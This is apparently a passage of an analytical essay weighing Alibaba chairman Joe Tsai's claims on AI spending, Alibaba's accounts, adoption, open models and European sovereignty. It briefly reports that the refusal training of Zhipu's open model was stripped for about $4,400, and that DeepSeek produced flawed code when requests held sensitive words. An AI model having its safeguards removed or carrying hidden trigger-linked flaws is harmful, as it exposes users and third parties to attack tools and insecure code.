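For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together that is about $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware (2026) counted for 2025. When Tsai spoke in Dubai, Bank of America was forecasting $641 billion of AI investment worldwide for 2026 and $739 billion for 2027, Khan reported. By October,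 these four companies were planning to spend about the 2027 amount in 2026, though not all of their capital spending is on AI.

Tsai's June estimate of more than $800 billion for "four or five companies" was reasonable. His Turin estimate of around $1 trillion this year looks too high and is close to what he predicted in June for 2027.

Rising budgets do not show whether AI spending is a bubble, because spending would also rise in a bubble. The companies' cash flow is more informative. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The $3 trillion in the title is Bloomberg's count of future spending that those four companies and Oracle had committed to by late October. It includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

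Tsai complained in 2025 that developers were building on spec, without commitments from customers. A long lease from a hyperscaler provides that commitment, but it only moves the risk of overbuilding to the tenant, which would still owe rent if demand fell short.

Developers who built data centers without customers in 2025 have probably found some since. In August 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the industry did not expect the shortage of AI computing to ease much before 2030, according to 观察者网's *阿里CEO：AI算力投入预计在三年内回本* (2026). Wu has a commercial interest in saying so because Alibaba sells computing, and a general shortage does not prove that any particular data center is full, but widespread empty data centers would be unlikely during one. In November lenders delayed loans to Asian data-center operators, including one of $6.6 billion, according to 鉅亨網's *66億美元貸款卡關* (2026).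 The lenders were reacting to new American chip rules, not to the lack of customers that Tsai had described, since those operators already served Chinese technology companies.

### Alibaba's accounts

According to Constantin, Tsai said in Turin that Alibaba had doubled its capital spending on computing infrastructure every year for three years and paid for its AI work with about $25 billion a year of free cash flow from e-commerce. The company's latest results do not fit either statement very well. The table combines figures from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Ganglani, and 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Operating profit in the table is adjusted EBITA, which excludes items such as write-downs and share-based pay.

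| Billion yuan (change on a year earlier) | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 67.7 (+75%) | 50.5 (+60%) |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 (+45%) | 61.0 (+53%) |
| Cloud operating profit | 5.6 (+133%) | 8.8 (+121%) |
| AI labs and applications, operating profit | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Net profit | 10.4 (−75%) | 64.4 (+213%) |

Alibaba's capital spending over the two quarters together was about 68% higher than a year earlier. That is less than a doubling, though spending on computing alone may have risen more. At nearly 60 billion yuan a quarter, Alibaba is spending at almost twice the average rate it pledged in February 2025. Other Chinese companies are also spending heavily. Tencent's capital spending, for example, rose 527% in the September quarter, to 81.4 billion yuan.

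Alibaba's e-commerce business no longer covers its capital spending, so the company now needs outside money too. Tsai's figure of $25 billion a year comes to $6.25 billion a quarter, while capital spending was about $10 billion in the June quarter and $7.5 billion in the next. In August the company sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, as 饶 reported, and it has paused share buybacks, according to 华尔街见闻's *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本*. Alibaba is in no danger of running out of money, since it had about $70 billion in cash and liquid investments at the end of June.

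The 75% fall in profit attracted the most attention, but much of it had causes other than AI spending. ABC News' *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026) linked the fall to that spending, but Alibaba also blamed smaller gains on its investments, a goodwill write-down and a provision, which 华尔街见闻 identified as money set aside for a €550 million European Union fine. New data centers reduce cash at once but reduce profit only gradually, because the company writes off their cost over several years.

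Operating profit is a better measure of what AI cost the company, and it fell by 30%, or 11.5 billion yuan. The loss at the division that develops Qwen and its apps grew by 10.6 billion yuan from a year before, so AI caused a large fall in profit, but not a 75% fall. The 213% rise in net profit in the September quarter is also a poor measure of AI's effect, because gains on investments and interest came to 73.3 billion yuan, more than the entire net profit.

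Cloud computing is the strongest evidence for Tsai's side. Its growth has accelerated and its profits have more than doubled. But if losses on models and apps are subtracted from those profits, the two AI divisions together lost about 8.2 billion yuan in the June quarter and 1.7 billion in the September quarter, after roughly breaking even a year earlier. These figures exclude any sales AI adds on Taobao.

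Wu is more confident about returns than Tsai was in Dubai. In August he told investors that spending on AI computing would pay for itself within three years at the current gross margin on AI products, 观察者网 reported. If the machines last five years, that would be a return of about 20% a year. But gross margin excludes research and marketing, which are among the main costs of developing Qwen and promoting its app. Shareholders do not seem to share Wu's confidence. 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% for the year by 20 November, although weak shopping revenue and the new chip rules give shareholders other reasons to sell.

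钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Wu said on 19 November that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and cut capital spending somewhat. He still expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, with cash flow turning positive later in 2028. Yicai's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he said the heaviest period is already ending, but the two Chinese accounts of the call agree with each other and are probably right. Wu attributed the possible cut to changes in government policy on computing, not to weak demand, so Alibaba may build less than it planned while customers are still waiting.

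## Adoption, national competition and dependence on foreign AI

Tsai's defense of AI spending depends on people and companies using AI on a vast scale, and he also judges countries by how much they use it. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2025, he argued that whoever has the strongest model leads for only a few weeks. In his view, the benefits come from use, so the society that uses AI most wins, even if another has the best model.

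Tsai has made the same argument elsewhere. In Hong Kong that November, he said the true measure of AI's success was adoption, not the sophistication of the models, according to HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth*. He said much the same at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026, Chen and Zheng report in *Alibaba Chairman Joseph Tsai Says AI’s Ultimate Aim Is Broad Social Benefit*. When the interviewer at Stanford asked whether the Chinese or the American approach would win, Tsai picked the society where most people "use AI and benefit from AI", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's transcript.

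AI use counts as adoption whether or not the company benefits from it, as Tsai's own company shows. In Paris, he said many chief executives would tell you that their engineers burn tokens while costs go up. He added that some of the heaviest AI users at Alibaba were playing with tools outside their own work and didn't realize the company was paying.

He also hasn't said whether he means the number of users or their share of the population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could have more users even with a much lower rate of use.

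### Whose technology people use

David Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the All-In podcast and was President Trump's AI adviser at the time of the summit, has made the opposing case that the United States must lead in both models and chips. He and Tsai both judge success by adoption, but they disagree on whether it matters whose technology people use. Sacks's measure is how much of the world runs on American technology.

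In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models, including Airbnb. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report found that Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Under Tsai's definition this counts in America's favor because it is American adoption, while under Sacks's it counts for China, and the chairmen treat it as a danger.

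The report also shows how hard adoption is to measure. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so their use of these models does not appear in anyone's sales figures. The chairmen used downloads instead. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, for the same reasons that apply to Qwen's own count.

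### Whether a lead can grow

Tsai's claim that leads last only weeks may be fair for the top few American laboratories, which often overtake one another, but it understates the gap between closed and open models, which Epoch AI puts at about four months.

A more serious objection is that a lead could grow. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,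 according to Bot Mutiny.

Followers have so far kept up in at least one important field, cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. According to the foreword of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee report, the model did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Followers can also use AI in their own research.

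It's plausible that leads in AI compound, but the gap between open and closed models doesn't yet show this clearly. The gap has widened since the release of R1, which is consistent with compounding but could be explained more simply by American companies having far more chips. If leads do start to compound, Tsai's measure wouldn't reflect it, because the most important use of AI would take place inside a few laboratories and hardly affect a count of users.

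### Companies, countries and armies

Tsai told the Stanford audience that AI is a race among companies but "shouldn't be a race between countries". He compared access to AI with access to water and air, and asked listeners to imagine one country denying another something essential to life. His example of a shared benefit was medical software that can detect pancreatic cancer early.

This is more a wish than a description, since governments already take part. The US government decides which chips Alibaba can buy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. Tsai himself described a winning society when the interviewer asked which approach would win, although the question invited that answer.

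Tsai understood the argument that whichever military develops AI faster will have supremacy. He proposed to limit the AI rivalry to the military and otherwise "let AI capabilities proliferate around the world."

Armies and civilians use the same models, which is a problem. In July 2026 a tender for a cyber training facility of China's People's Liberation Army required bidders to integrate DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another military project called for four Chinese companies' models for a network with no internet connection. The chairmen said large American companies were using some of the same model families.

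Open models make Tsai's line especially hard to draw. In Paris he said that a company that downloads Qwen has "nothing to do with Alibaba" afterwards. The same applies to an army that downloads Qwen, and Alibaba can't stop it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if its weights are open, other people can train it to stop refusing. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the House report, cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

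Countries need not withhold medical AI from one another, because they can cooperate on cancer screening without sharing the most capable general models. But Tsai wants general capabilities to spread, and armies can use those too.

### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", which bars them from US defense contracts. The list has 188 entries, from state-owned arms makers to private technology companies, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026).

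The Pentagon gave two grounds, saying that Alibaba was affiliated with the commission that supervises China's state-owned assets and that it contributed to the defense industrial base through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both claims concern institutional ties and, as Tang reports them, neither is about a specific military operation.

Alibaba sued later that month in federal court in San Jose. It said it has an independent board, holds no military license and has no relationship with the state-assets commission. Alibaba argued in its petition that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate." A spokesperson also denied that Alibaba was part of any strategy of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and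 the military, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026).

The point about the regulator is strong, because a definition that treats regulation as affiliation would cover almost any company in China. But it may not be enough to win. In 2025 a US judge rejected the Chinese drone maker DJI's attempt to get off the same list, and DJI has appealed.

On 26 October 2026 a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against a contract restriction, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The restriction stopped the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, and some influential Washington lobbying firms had already dropped Chinese clients because of it. But the judge did not rule on Alibaba's challenge to the listing itself, the Chinese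 news site ifeng.com reported, citing Bloomberg. The injunction therefore left Alibaba on the list and did not settle whether the Pentagon's allegations are true.

### China's grid, engineers and factories

Although Tsai rejects the idea of a national race, he often explains why China is well placed in AI. He has said that China invests about $90 billion a year in its power grid, and in Paris he said that 15 years of government spending had made electricity cheaper and its delivery more efficient. In Hong Kong he also cited low-cost data-center construction and a large supply of science and engineering graduates, according to HKU Business School.

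These are advantages for a cloud company, since data centers need a lot of power and take years to connect where the grid is weak. Cheap electricity can also partly make up for weaker chips, because a company can afford to run more of them, but it can't replace chips the company is unable to buy or make. China therefore benefits most from its advantage in electricity if its own chip production grows, which is one reason Alibaba's chip subsidiary matters so much.

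According to 陈, Tsai said in Turin in October 2026 that China accounts for about 30% of the world's industrial output and that its factories have accumulated valuable manufacturing data. Developers could train models on that data. China also makes the hardware for electric cars and robots, so Tsai expects it to do well once AI moves from screens into machines.

The weak point is that manufacturers own the data. In Paris, Tsai described this data as proprietary and advised companies to keep it behind their own firewalls and train their own models on it. If Chinese manufacturers take the same advice, China's factory data will be split among many companies, and no AI developer will benefit from the whole 30%. Europe has similar data, as Tsai pointed out. Alibaba Cloud already works with BMW and Siemens in China on design, testing and quality control.

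### Scarcity and underinvestment

In Turin, the interviewer asked whether constraints such as American chip restrictions had made Chinese companies more inventive. Tsai agreed and compared the companies to a child whose parents aren't rich. Constantin quoted him as saying, "If you are scraping all along, that drives you."

There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek trained V3 on a small cluster with very careful engineering, and Alibaba now trains Qwen on chips of its own design. In April 2024 Tsai thought Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. By 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by months, and six Chinese models ranked above the best American open model in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. These comparisons measure different things, but the gap probably narrowed a great deal while the chip restrictions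 were in force.

Chinese companies may have narrowed the gap partly by learning from American models, and not only through good engineering. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said the six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The chairmen go further and say that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on distillation. It can't explain all of that progress, though, since DeepSeek published methods that other engineers could study and reuse.

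Tsai's view of scarcity is also hard to reconcile with his call in Paris for Chinese companies to spend more on AI infrastructure. If a shortage of computing power were an advantage on balance, he would have no reason to want more of it. The two views are consistent only if scarcity has taught engineers useful habits that they would keep after it ended.

The export controls also have drawbacks that Tsai's comparison leaves out. They hurt Alibaba's cloud business, as he admitted in 2024, and changes in government policy may now lead the company to build fewer data centers than it planned. The controls probably made Chinese companies more efficient but also left them with less computing power than they could have sold.

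### The pitch to Europe

In Paris, Tsai said he had spent two weeks in Europe hearing about sovereignty, which Europeans defined in many different ways. He reduced these definitions to two concerns: data privacy and the "kill switch", the fear that another country could turn off technology Europe depends on. He argued that an open model solves both because a company can download it to its own data center, train it further on its own data and keep everything behind its own firewall.

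*UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has also raised the risk of being cut off and said that the UK needs its own AI for this reason. Tsai's offer to protect Europeans from this risk is hard to reconcile with what he told the Stanford students three months earlier, when he found it hard to imagine a country withholding something as essential as AI.

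Tsai's interviewer asked how Europe could trust China if the United States had just surprised it. "You can't. That's the short answer," Tsai said, because nobody can rely on a foreign government never to do them harm. Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026) also reported the reply. He then advised Europe to stop relying on a single source of AI and add a second, even if it later built its own.

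The answer was candid, and it was also a good sales argument, because a downloaded model becomes more attractive the less a customer trusts foreign governments. The advice is sound if the customer can switch, since a second supplier then reduces the damage the first can do. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

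Tsai was less careful about the alternatives. He was wrong to say in Paris that "all the American players" had closed their models, since Google and others still publish open ones. In Paris he also called open source "one of the approaches" to "some degree of sovereignty", but in Turin in October he called it "the only way to go". Even if he was right about open source, Europe could follow his advice without using Chinese models. That same week, the French company Mistral presented its Large 4 as the strongest open model built outside China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. But a large German technology company had just dropped Mistral for Chinese open models, so European buyers do not always choose European ones.

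### What a download secures

Tsai is right about models that a company has already downloaded. The company can keep using them even if the developer changes the terms for later versions, as IANS explained. He is also largely right about privacy. The House chairmen, among the sharpest critics of Chinese models, accept that running them on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

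Downloading a model gives no right to the next version, however, and models become outdated quickly. The chairmen say some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Alibaba has also kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, so European companies can use it only through a paid service that Alibaba can switch off.

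Downloading a model doesn't remove what its developer put into it. Open weights are billions of numbers, and a user can't read them the way a programmer reads source code. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee cited research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked flaws in code written by DeepSeek to politically sensitive words in the request. Such flaws could be an unintended side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, but they would still be dangerous. The research doesn't show that Qwen behaves the same way, but a company that uses Qwen would have to test for it.

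Open weights at least let outsiders run such tests without the developer's permission. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is studying Chinese open models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access, Stanciuc reported. The Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

The largest gap in the pitch is computing, because a company can own a copy of a model and still depend on someone else for the machines to run it. Gerut (2026), in *Getting control where we can*, notes that most of the chips behind Europe's plans for sovereign AI come from the United States, so the kill switch moves from the model to the hardware. Tsai acknowledged part of this in Turin when he said Europe needed to build its own computing infrastructure, and he praised its new specialist cloud companies. In Paris he had proposed that companies using Qwen could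 also rent computing from Alibaba, which would be convenient but would make them dependent on Alibaba again.
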